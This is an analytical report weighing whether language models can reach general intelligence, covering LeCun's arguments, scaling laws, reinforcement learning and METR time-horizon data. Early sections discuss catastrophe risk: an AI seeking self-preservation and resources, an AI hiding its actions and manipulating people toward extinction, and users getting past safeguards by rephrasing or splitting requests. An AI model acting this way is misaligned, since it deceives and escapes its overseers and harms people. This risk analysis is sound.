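Andrew Ng did not need this arithmetic because he asserted directly that the total was tiny when he forecast a wait of hundreds or thousands of years. Anyone who argues from the limits of LLMs has to show that p is small and then use different evidence to show that q is small too.

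### The risk if AGI does arrive

Both versions of the argument concern when AGI will come. Neither changes the chance that AGI, once it exists, leads to catastrophe.

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) divides the case for doom into two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. A "survival story" is a way for one of the premises to turn out false. In the story called a technical plateau, scientific barriers keep AI from ever becoming extremely powerful, which makes the first premise false without challenging the second. LeCun makes a weaker claim. He thinks large language models face a barrier, but he expects machines to surpass people eventually by another route.

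Suppose, again only for illustration, that r, the chance of catastrophe given AGI, is 10%. With p at 0.10 and q at 0.25, the chance that AGI arrives by the chosen date and leads to catastrophe is about 3.3%. Cutting p to 0.01 reduces it to about 2.6%. This reduction comes entirely from the lower chance of AGI, because r is unchanged.

LeCun has separate arguments for thinking that r is low. Business Insider reports that he backed his remark about intelligence and the desire to dominate by noting that Einstein was neither rich nor powerful. The Brown Daily Herald reports his claim that world models can have "guardrail objectives", so that by construction they "will not knowingly produce actions that will produce dangerous results". The word "knowingly" matters because the guardrail works only if the machine predicts the danger correctly and its designers thought to rule that danger out. The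 guardrail also protects people only from machines that have it, and somebody else may build AGI first without it.

There is also a case for a higher r on LeCun's route. Swoboda and colleagues summarize the standard worry that a machine pursuing almost any goal has reason to preserve itself and acquire resources, because both help it succeed. This worry applies most directly to a machine that plans its actions to meet an objective, which is the kind LeCun wants to build.

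### Whether catastrophe requires AGI

The best reason to think so is how much an AI would have to accomplish. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation describes how he and two colleagues tried to find a way for AI to kill everyone. Launching all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To cause extinction, an AI would have to adopt it as an objective, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and then keep operating without them. Vermeer does not mention AGI, but a system that could do all of this would need something close to it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) similarly suggests that a major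 existential risk might require humanlike understanding across many domains and the ability to carry out complex long-term plans. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with help from more than 100 independent experts, concluded in February that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, although they were improving in relevant areas.

All this concerns extinction and loss of control, but catastrophe is a wider category. By Vermeer's standard, a plague with 800,000 survivors would not count as extinction. People who want to cause a disaster can supply the objective and the laboratory themselves and use AI only for the expertise, which does not obviously require AGI. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological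 or chemical weapons. It is still unclear how far the difficulty of getting materials and doing the physical work would stop such people. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a slower path, in which AI-driven manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption weaken institutions until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. This assumes that the damage builds up faster than societies can repair it, which is hard to establish in advance. Misuse is the stronger objection. LeCun's answer, given in Seoul and reported by 박, is that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that users could still sometimes get harmful outputs despite such safeguards by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. When a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can remove the safeguards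 more easily, and the developer cannot recall the model.

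## The technical case that language models cannot reach general intelligence

Of the four premises, the claim that LLM-based systems will not reach AGI has the most technical argument behind it. LeCun, who has supplied many of the best-known arguments, usually presents them together. In March 2024, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that LLMs cannot understand the physical world, keep persistent memories, reason or plan, or can do so only in "a very primitive way". His arguments for these limitations are largely separate, so a person could accept some and reject others.

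### Errors that multiply

An LLM generates text autoregressively. It produces one token at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones, including any that were mistakes. For a debate at New York University in March 2023, LeCun prepared a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". His argument supposes that each new token has a chance e of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable answers, that these chances are independent, and that an answer never recovers from a mistake. An answer of n tokens is then still acceptable with probability

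(1 − e)^n

| Chance of a mistake per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

At an error rate of 1% per token, the chance that an answer is still right halves about every 70 tokens, or two or three sentences. In posts reproduced on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun conceded that training can lower the error rate, but wrote that "one simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". He proposed making LLMs non-autoregressive.

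Even on these assumptions, "doomed" is too strong. The formula limits how long a model can work reliably at a given error rate, and cutting the error rate tenfold extends that length about tenfold. General intelligence requires finishing jobs as long as the ones people finish, which the formula does not rule out. It can't require flawless work of unlimited length, because people make mistakes too.

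The assumptions are doubtful anyway. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether real systems have a constant error rate, make independent errors and cannot recover from them. LeCun himself told Fridman that independence was "a very strong assumption". If a model's errors all fall in a tenth of its 1,000-token answers, where it gets one token in ten wrong, its average error rate is still 1%, but 90% of its answers are flawless.

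Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, offer a reason to expect uneven errors. They cite a finding that only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. These key tokens, they argue, carry most of the risk, while the others get easier as context builds up. If an answer has k key tokens, its chance of staying correct is roughly

(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_other)^(n − k)

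If the other tokens are almost never wrong, only the number of key tokens, k, matters. But if k is always 9% of the total, n, and key tokens are wrong 1% of the time, a 1,000-token answer has a 40% chance of being free of errors and a 10,000-token answer has a 0.01% chance. The probability still decays exponentially with length, only more slowly. Avoiding exponential decay requires k to grow more slowly than n, which Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize but have not measured. They call their framework a synthesis and say that the predicted curves are not fitted to data.

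Recovery makes a bigger difference. If a model that has gone wrong has a chance r of getting back on track with each further token, the probability of being on track settles at r/(e + r), where e is the chance of going wrong with each token. If e is 1% and r is 5%, that probability is about 83%, whether the answer is a thousand tokens long or a million.

LLMs do sometimes recover from their errors. In *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor observes that a model reasoning in writing can reach a wrong estimate and then revise it, so the chance of error can go down as well as up. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) counts the inability to roll back an early error as the main structural weakness of these models. The wrong token does stay in the text, but the model can write that it was wrong and continue from the correction.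 *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) derives formal results about long outputs by assuming that later tokens never undo an earlier error. That assumption fails for an agent that runs its program, reads the failed tests and edits the code.

Another contributor to the LessWrong discussion gave different grounds for the argument. No model reproduces the statistics of human writing exactly, so the longer it writes, the less its text resembles its training data, and the fewer examples it has of how to recover. LLMs should therefore do worst at work that people correct in private, such as scientific papers, whose readers never see the abandoned drafts. This argument is more serious than the formula, though its author had become "less and less convinced" of doom by the end of the exchange. Developers can also train a model by reinforcement learning on its own attempts,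 which gives it practice at recovering from mistakes.

### What happens over long tasks

Experiments partly support LeCun. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers. At each turn the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Since the researchers supplied the knowledge and the plan, the model could fail only in carrying out the plan.

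Nearly all the models got the first step right. But when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best of the first group tested, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Its error rate rose as the task went on, which is worse than LeCun's formula predicts. To find out why, the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more errors a model's history contained, the more it made. Larger models handled long histories better but were just as affected by their own past mistakes.

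"Thinking" models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to reason in writing before they answer, did not have this problem. The accuracy of the Qwen3 thinking models at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. In a test of how many additions a model could carry out in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176 and the next best model managed 432. If the error rate is constant, GPT-5's result implies about one uncorrected mistake in 10,000 steps. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that adding up numbers is much simpler than real work, but compounding error should be most visible in long tasks like this one, where a single mistake makes the final total wrong.

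*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accuracy on repetitive tasks drops sharply at a certain length, because the error rate grows as the output gets longer. The assumption that e is constant is therefore wrong in both directions, since some models get worse as they go and others correct themselves.

The evidence from realistic tasks is harder to interpret. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need for the task. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. Ord now thinks failure becomes less likely as a task goes on. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that the usual data, success rates plotted against task length, cannot settle whether this is true. A mixture of hard and easy tasks,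 each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve as failure rates that fall within every task.

Zhao then ran four experiments on two open reasoning models and found that asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the steps shared by the short and long versions of a task. Errors cannot have compounded yet at the start of a task, so something else about longer tasks made the same steps harder. On both models, the largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the prompt.

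Length and difficulty are similarly hard to separate in records of agents at work. In *Adaptive Consistency Graph for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), a standard agent solved 85% of the coding tasks on which its runs were short and 35% of those on which they were long, but hard tasks also take longer. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that early drift did less damage in longer tasks with more tools, apparently because the agent had more chances to correct its course.

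Engineers can also add the correction from outside. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The researchers gave each move to a separate call to an LLM, which saw only what it needed for that move, and repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If a single call is right with probability p and all wrong votes go to one rival answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

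1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p at 99%, a lead of three votes gives the whole solution about a one-in-three chance of having no errors. A lead of four raises that to about 99%. The actual system made no errors, and it used fairly small models without extended reasoning.

This result nearly refutes the view that a reliable system cannot be built from autoregressive parts. But the method works only if the right answer is the most common one at each step, so voting fails when the models share a misconception. People also chose the steps in advance, whereas a general intelligence would have to break up its own tasks, most of which do not divide as neatly as a puzzle.

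### The child and the text

LeCun's second argument is about the data LLMs learn from. IT Home's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* reported his current version in November 2026. Developers train a typical LLM on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, nearly all the public text on the internet, which comes to 60 to 90 terabytes at three bytes per token. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 115 terabytes through vision alone. LeCun rounds both totals to 100 terabytes and concludes that training on text will never produce human-level AI.

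He gave Fridman rather different numbers in 2024.

| | March 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes: 20 terabytes | 20 to 30 trillion tokens at 3 bytes: 60 to 90 terabytes |
| Child's vision | 16,000 hours at 20 megabytes a second: 1,150 terabytes | 16,000 hours at 2 megabytes a second: 115 terabytes |
| Vision compared with text | About 58 times as much | 1.3 to 1.9 times as much |

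The gap between a child's data and an LLM's has almost closed, mainly because LeCun now uses a tenth of his earlier figure for the optic nerve, but his conclusion has not changed. In 2024 he could say that a child takes in far more data than an LLM. On the current figures the amounts are about equal, so volume can't explain why the child understands the physical world better, and the argument now has to be that text is the wrong kind of data.

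Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn from data. A camera pointed at television static produces many bytes and teaches nothing, and much of what a child sees is nearly identical to what they saw a moment before. Fridman objected that language is already compressed, since people have picked out what was worth saying. LeCun replied, much as he and Browning had argued in 2022, that most of what babies learn by watching never gets written down. Fridman thought a model could still piece together gravity from a vast number of jokes about dropped cups. They disagreed about what text contains, and counting bytes does not help resolve that.

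Blind people are a better test of the visual comparison. In *The Next AI Race Exposes the Limits of Language*, Thorbecke (2026) discusses Helen Keller, the deaf and blind writer often cited as proof that language is the best route to intelligence, and notes that Keller learned the word "water" while she felt water running over her hand. That supports LeCun's belief that words need some connection to the senses, but it is evidence against giving the 115 terabytes any special importance. LeCun says touch has a similar bandwidth to vision, so he could redo the calculation for Keller, but he would then have to explain why one sense is enough.

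Wilkins (2026) reports in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* that children also learn language itself more efficiently than LLMs do. Needing more text is a real weakness of LLMs, but they do learn language when they are given enough text.

The argument about text has little bearing on models that developers also train on images and video. Enough video exists to supply 115 terabytes, which is fewer than 60,000 hours if an hour of compressed video takes two gigabytes. LeCun knows this, and separately objects to how such models learn from video.

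### World models and planning

LeCun thinks that building a world model by predicting words is hopeless and that building one by predicting pixels has already failed. A model can assign a probability to every possible next word because its vocabulary is finite, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible frame of video. If a camera pans across a room, a system might predict a wall but not the painting on it or the texture of the carpet. LeCun told Fridman that his group at Meta had spent ten years trying to learn good representations by predicting video pixels, and called the result "a complete failure".

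His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Take a clip x with part of it missing and the complete clip y. An encoder, which is a neural network, turns each into a list of numbers that describes it, s(x) and s(y). A second network, the predictor P, tries to work out the description of the complete clip from that of the damaged one. Training reduces the difference between

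P(s(x)) and s(y)

The system never has to reconstruct the carpet, so the encoder can leave out the texture if it is unpredictable. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun compares this with the gas law, which relates pressure to temperature and ignores the position of every molecule. Developers turn a JEPA into a world model by also giving the predictor an action, so that it predicts the description of what the action would lead to.

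This training task has an easy but useless solution, in which the encoder gives every input the same description and the predictor is always right without learning anything. Researchers call this collapse. One remedy is to add mismatched examples and train the system to give them a bad score. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun preferred to do without such examples and to require descriptions that are informative as well as predictable.

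In LeCun's 2022 outline, the machine can then plan by searching for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost. Because every part of the system is differentiable, the machine can calculate which small changes to the actions would reduce the cost, make them and repeat. Engineers have planned this way with hand-built models for decades. LeCun adds a model that the machine learns for itself, ideally in layers, with the upper layers making vaguer predictions over longer periods.

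Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, showed that JEPA works for short physical tasks. Its developers trained it on more than a million hours of internet video and then on about 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. It could then plan the movements of arms in laboratories it had not seen in training. For longer tasks, such as picking up an object and putting it down somewhere else, people supplied pictures of the intermediate goals. Choosing those goals is the hierarchical planning that LeCun said in April 2026 nobody knew how to do. He considers this the most important difficulty, and JEPA has not yet overcome it.

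LeCun's experience with video is good evidence against the methods his group tried, but it can't show that no generative model will learn a usable world model. A model might predict the carpet badly and still learn that cups fall. A network trained to predict tokens also doesn't have to be shallow. In a debate with LeCun covered by The Decoder, the researcher Brown compared token prediction to evolution, in which a simple rule applied on a vast scale produced complicated organisms. Brown cited studies of LLMs' internal circuits which suggest that the models develop pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed.

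LeCun's argument about reasoning has held up less well. He told Fridman that the reasoning in LLMs must be primitive because they use the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the question is. That was a fair description of a model that answers at once, but a model can use more computation on a harder problem by writing more tokens. In tests by Sinha and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 could not do more than six additions in one turn when it had to answer directly, while R1, the thinking version, did over 100. LeCun had expected systems to learn to plan their answers within a few years, but he thought their blueprint would be "extremely different from" that of autoregressive LLMs, whereas R1 still produces one token after another.

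At Brown University in 2026, he made the narrower complaint that "almost none" of the agents people were building could predict the outcome of their actions. Software agents can often manage without such predictions because they can run a program, see what happens and undo it. Trial and error is much less useful to a surgeon or a general, whose actions often can't be undone. But an agent is hardly safer because it can't foresee the results of an irreversible action.

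LeCun's proposal has computational demands of its own. A network would give each whole answer a single score, called its energy, and the system would search for the answer with the lowest energy. Turning these scores into probabilities requires adding up a quantity over every possible answer. *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) describes the token-by-token method as spreading the same computation over many steps, each with a sum over one vocabulary. A system that only needs the best answer can skip the sum over all answers, but it still has to search.

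### Fixed weights

Developers set an LLM's weights, its adjustable parameters, during training and normally don't change them afterward. The model can use anything in its context, the text it is currently processing, but nothing it works out during a conversation changes the weights. In the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*, LeCun again listed persistent memory among the four abilities that LLMs lack. Of all the objections, this one relates most directly to the meaning of general intelligence, which includes learning new tasks as well as performing them.

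LeCun told Manyika that training a system beforehand is a poor substitute for learning on the job. Developers can pay experts to answer common questions, but the uncommon ones are endless, and a system that seemed brilliant can look "totally stupid" when it meets them. A person in a new job has the same trouble but overcomes it by learning. Someone who can no longer form new memories may reason well through a conversation, but would probably not keep that job for a month.

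Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, extends the objection to neural networks in general. Bui calls them "static function approximators" and argues that they cannot reorganize their own structure and so will not become generally intelligent at any scale. This is a conceptual argument, not a proof. A computer's processor is also static, but it can run new programs because its memory changes. Similarly, an LLM that reads and writes its own notes has a memory that changes, even though its weights are fixed.

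Notes are one of several ways around the problem. The simplest is to put more into the context, since LLMs can pick up a new task from a few examples without any change to their weights. But more context can also make them perform worse. Zhao's models did worse when given longer lists, and the models that Sinha and colleagues tested without thinking enabled imitated their own past errors. An agent can instead save notes in files and look up only what it needs. Notes work better for facts and instructions than for skills. For example, a person who forgot everything overnight could get to work by following written directions, but could hardly learn the violin that way.

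Developers can also collect what a model did in use, train the next version on it and release that version later. This is slow compared with a person, who can use a lesson the next day, but the lesson then reaches every copy at once. The most ambitious approach is to update the weights while the model is working. The main difficulty is catastrophic forgetting. The same weights hold old and new knowledge, so training on new material alone tends to overwrite the old. Researchers mix in old examples, confine the changes to a small set of extra weights, or protect the weights that existing skills depend on most. These methods reduce forgetting, but they usually require more computation or limit how much the model can newly learn.

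Updating weights would not satisfy every critic. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that people still do the difficult part of every problem. They choose the task, the training data, the design of the network and often the wording of the prompt, and the machine adjusts numbers. Roitblat calls this "anthropogenic debt". The Towers of Hanoi system is a good example, since people divided up the puzzle before giving it to any model.

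The charge is less convincing as evidence of a permanent limit. Evolution, parents and teachers also supply much of what a person needs to think, and we still consider people intelligent. Roitblat also claims that current models can only report insights that people have already published. His example is the insight that dominoes cannot cover a checkerboard with two opposite corners missing, because each domino covers one red and one black square and the missing corners are the same color. AI systems have since solved open problems in mathematics that had no published answers, so this claim is out of date.

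### Proofs, conjectures and costs

Very little of the technical case has been proved. The formula (1 − e)^n follows from its assumptions, but those assumptions do not describe systems that check their work. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* also derives a ceiling on reliability for each task, set by how uncertain the right output remains once the input is known. This ceiling applies to every architecture, so it gives no reason to expect more from a JEPA than from an LLM.

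| Argument | Kind of claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes compound until long answers fail | Proof, on assumptions that real systems violate | Success that levels off with length because systems correct themselves |
| Text leaves out what children learn by watching | Empirical conjecture | A model trained only on text that handles unfamiliar physical situations |
| Predicting pixels or video tokens cannot produce a world model | Empirical conjecture | A generative video model that plans well for a robot |
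| Fixed weights rule out general intelligence | Empirical conjecture | An LLM with notes and periodic retraining that masters new jobs |
| LLMs need far more examples than people do | Claim about efficiency | An LLM that learns a new skill from as few examples as a person |

The conjectures may be right, and LeCun's long experience with video gives his view of it some weight. But they are forecasts about what engineers will fail to do, and repeated failures with some methods are only moderate evidence for them.

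The claim about efficiency is the best supported in the table, but it is the weakest evidence that LLMs cannot reach AGI. Suppose a machine needs 200,000 hours of practice to learn to drive, which LeCun says a teenager can do in 20. The machine needs 10,000 times as much practice, but developers can copy what it learns. If they copy it to a million cars, the practice comes to 12 minutes per car, whereas every teenager has to start from scratch.

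Inefficiency becomes a barrier when there is not enough data. If nearly all public text amounts to 20 to 30 trillion tokens, a method that needs ten times as much human writing cannot get it. Developers can generate practice problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. This will be harder for running a company or negotiating a treaty, where results may take years to appear and each case differs from the last.

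## What scaling has shown so far

Whether a shortage of text limits LLMs depends on how much more text a better model needs. Developers estimate this with scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's prediction error to the model's size and the amount of training data.

### What a scaling law predicts

During pretraining, the first stage of training, an LLM learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Researchers then measure its error on text it was not trained on. If the model gave the token that came next a probability of P, its loss on that token is −ln P, and researchers average this loss over many tokens. Raising e to the power of the average loss gives the perplexity. A model with a perplexity of 7 has the same average loss as one that always splits its probability equally among seven tokens, including the correct one.

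Researchers at OpenAI showed in 2020 that loss falls along a power law as developers add parameters, data or computing power. Two years later, a team at DeepMind fitted the version that people now usually quote:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. DeepMind's estimates were 1.69 for E, 406.4 for A, 410.7 for B, 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β. The table applies these estimates to a model the size of Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained for the study, and to two larger ones.

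| Parameters | Training tokens | Relative computing power | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1 | 1.94 | 6.9 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100 | 1.81 | 6.1 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000 | 1.75 | 5.8 |

Under this formula, improvement never stops, but each step down the table takes a hundred times as much compute as the last and yields about half as much improvement.

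The formula predicts a model's loss but not its abilities. Loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy, so a model can lower it by guessing common words slightly better or by getting much better at the rare token that completes an argument. Abilities can also appear suddenly while the underlying accuracy rises smoothly. Suppose a problem takes 50 steps and every step must be right. A model that gets 90% of steps right solves such problems about 0.5% of the time, and one that gets 99% right solves them about 61% of the time. No one could have predicted from the loss curve alone when this jump would happen or for which problems. The curve therefore doesn't show that scaling will lead to AGI, or that an ability missing today will stay missing.

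People who train these models still trust loss, mostly from experience. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of a modern system's intelligence comes from training it to predict a very large body of data, and that other techniques mainly harness that intelligence. Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, is more reserved. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it leaves out everything the model learns later. Since 2024, models have learned a great deal after pretraining.

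### From more text to more practice

If the supply of text is fixed, the formula limits how much larger models can improve. LeCun estimates that a typical training set has at most 30 trillion tokens, which he says includes nearly all public text. With D held at that number, the last term stays at about 0.07, and even a model with unlimited parameters cannot get its loss below about 1.76. The largest model in the table would need almost five times as much text. The 1.76 figure is not a hard limit, because DeepMind's constants describe the methods of 2022 and developers can clean text, reuse it or add other kinds of data. But adding parameters alone would bring smaller and smaller improvements.

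Forecasters in 2025 expected public text to run out around 2028. Pretraining ran into trouble sooner, at least at OpenAI. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) treats it as common knowledge that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) observed that by August 2025 developers had completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's and greatly expanded reinforcement learning, without any very large jump in ability. Critics who had said that scaling alone would disappoint had their best evidence in this period.

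Progress continued because developers had found another way to use computing power, which was reinforcement learning. They give a pretrained model a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a mathematics puzzle, and have it write out its reasoning. If the answer is right, they adjust the weights to make such reasoning more likely, and they repeat this over many problems. The correct solutions can also serve as training data for the next model. This kind of reinforcement learning became workable only once pretrained models were fairly good, because if a model never reaches a right answer, there is nothing to reinforce. It needs little new text but many problems that a computer can grade.

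Reinforcement learning after pretraining has produced large gains. GPQA Diamond is a set of science questions that people with doctorates in the field can mostly answer but other people mostly cannot, even with a search engine. GPT-4 did only slightly better than chance on it in 2023. In 2024 OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to the pretrained network behind GPT-4o, and the resulting model, o1, scored about 70%. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, o1's successor. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a general index of capability and o3 scored 149. Pretraining loss therefore did not reflect one of the biggest improvements of the period.

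Models trained this way can also use more computation on each answer, either by reasoning for longer or by making many attempts and choosing the most common result. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on programming problems kept rising as its reasoning time increased, up to 100 times the usual length.

Spending on reinforcement learning cannot keep growing at its early pace. If it makes up 1% of a company's training budget, the company can multiply it by 50 before it reaches half. After that, the spending can grow only about as fast as the budget. A trend that depends on moving money from one stage of training to another may rise steeply for a few years and then flatten, even if nothing has gone wrong.

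Meanwhile, pretraining has recovered. With his proposal, Pachocki published the losses of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. The post by gw offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once and then used computing power it already had. If that is right, the recent rapid fall is partly catching up, and extrapolating it far into the future would be a mistake. But the earlier stall would then have come from one company's difficulties, not from a limit of the method.

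The chart is weaker evidence for scaling in the strict sense, because it plots loss against release date, not computing power, and the test text comes from OpenAI's own code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces a comment that credits much of the recent acceleration to using computing power more efficiently. Efficiency comes from new ideas about training, so people who always said that scale would need help from new ideas can fairly count this in their favor, although these ideas arrived quickly and did not replace the LLM.

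### Predictions about what LLMs could not do

LeCun made his best-known prediction of this kind on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT. He said it is obvious that an object on a table will move if you push the table. But he believed that no text explains this, and said that a machine trained on text, even "your GPT-5000", would never learn it. In March 2023, GPT-4 correctly answered that the object would move.

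This refutes the example more clearly than the idea behind it. A model could have learned the answer from the interview, which by 2023 was available as text and explained what happens to the object, or, in GPT-4's case, from images, because OpenAI had trained it on images as well as text. But a model could also have learned how things behave on a moving surface from the many ordinary texts about trays, trucks and ships. One right answer isn't enough to tell which explanation is correct. Several hundred unfamiliar arrangements of objects would be a better test, and a fairer one to LeCun, who used the table to represent everything people know but never bother to write down.

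Gary Marcus worded his prediction more carefully. In 2022, people asked him to name a task that even a GPT-10 would fail if nobody added new ideas. He promised to post a video admitting he was wrong if a model "just like GPT-3", only bigger, could read whole novels, watch whole movies and answer subtle questions about the characters' motives. Nobody has built that model, and no company has a reason to. Today's systems that can process movies have all had training that GPT-3 never had. His prediction is therefore unlikely to be proved wrong, but we can learn little from it about the systems that exist.

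He also cited the paper introducing BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. The paper found that some abilities improved with scale while others did not, and concluded that progress would require "new approaches, rather than scale alone". Scores on a selection of the hardest BIG-bench questions later rose steadily as developers increased training computation a thousandfold, so at least some of the apparent limits to scaling in 2022 were temporary.

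LeCun's claims about reasoning and planning are broader and harder to test. In October 2023 he said that current models were not capable of "real reasoning". The success of later models does not make that description of the 2023 models false, but he also offered it as a reason to think the whole approach was far from human level, and that forecast has done badly. Mathematics is a good test because a proof that a computer has checked step by step cannot succeed by sounding plausible. As late as October 2025, it was reasonable to say that mathematicians used LLMs mainly to search the literature. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859, followed in November 2026 with the help of AI. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) lists a formalization of a generalized version in the proof-checking language Lean, along with formally verified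 progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. No training set contained these results, because nobody had them. It is no longer credible that the systems only appear to reason, though a skeptic can still say that they reason in a strange or inefficient way.

The record on planning is more mixed. Long proofs and large programs take some planning, but agents still plan research projects badly.

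Optimists have made bad predictions too. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said AI might be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later said this had come true at Anthropic and some companies it worked with, but it had plainly not come true for programming in general.

### Measuring tasks by how long people need

Single examples are easy to select after the fact. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, has a more systematic record. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time t that a person needs:

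P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The number b sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length t at which its chance of success is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of about that length, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

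| Date | Best-known measurement | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 50 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models, on new and harder tasks | Up to 27 hours |

METR changed its tasks along the way, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Taken at face value, they show about five doublings in 20 months, or one every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth each year. From 2019 to early 2025, the doubling time was about seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year. Growth had not flattened by November, though it may still do so as reinforcement learning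 takes up more of the budget.

The speed of improvement is better established than any single time horizon. In METR (2026), a January revision of the method, only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had measured human times, and the rest were estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for that uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times, however, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR hired better people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

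Another objection is that task length may not track difficulty consistently. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises with length roughly as METR assumes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the earlier progress less impressive, but it does not account for any of the progress in the table, which starts at 50 minutes.

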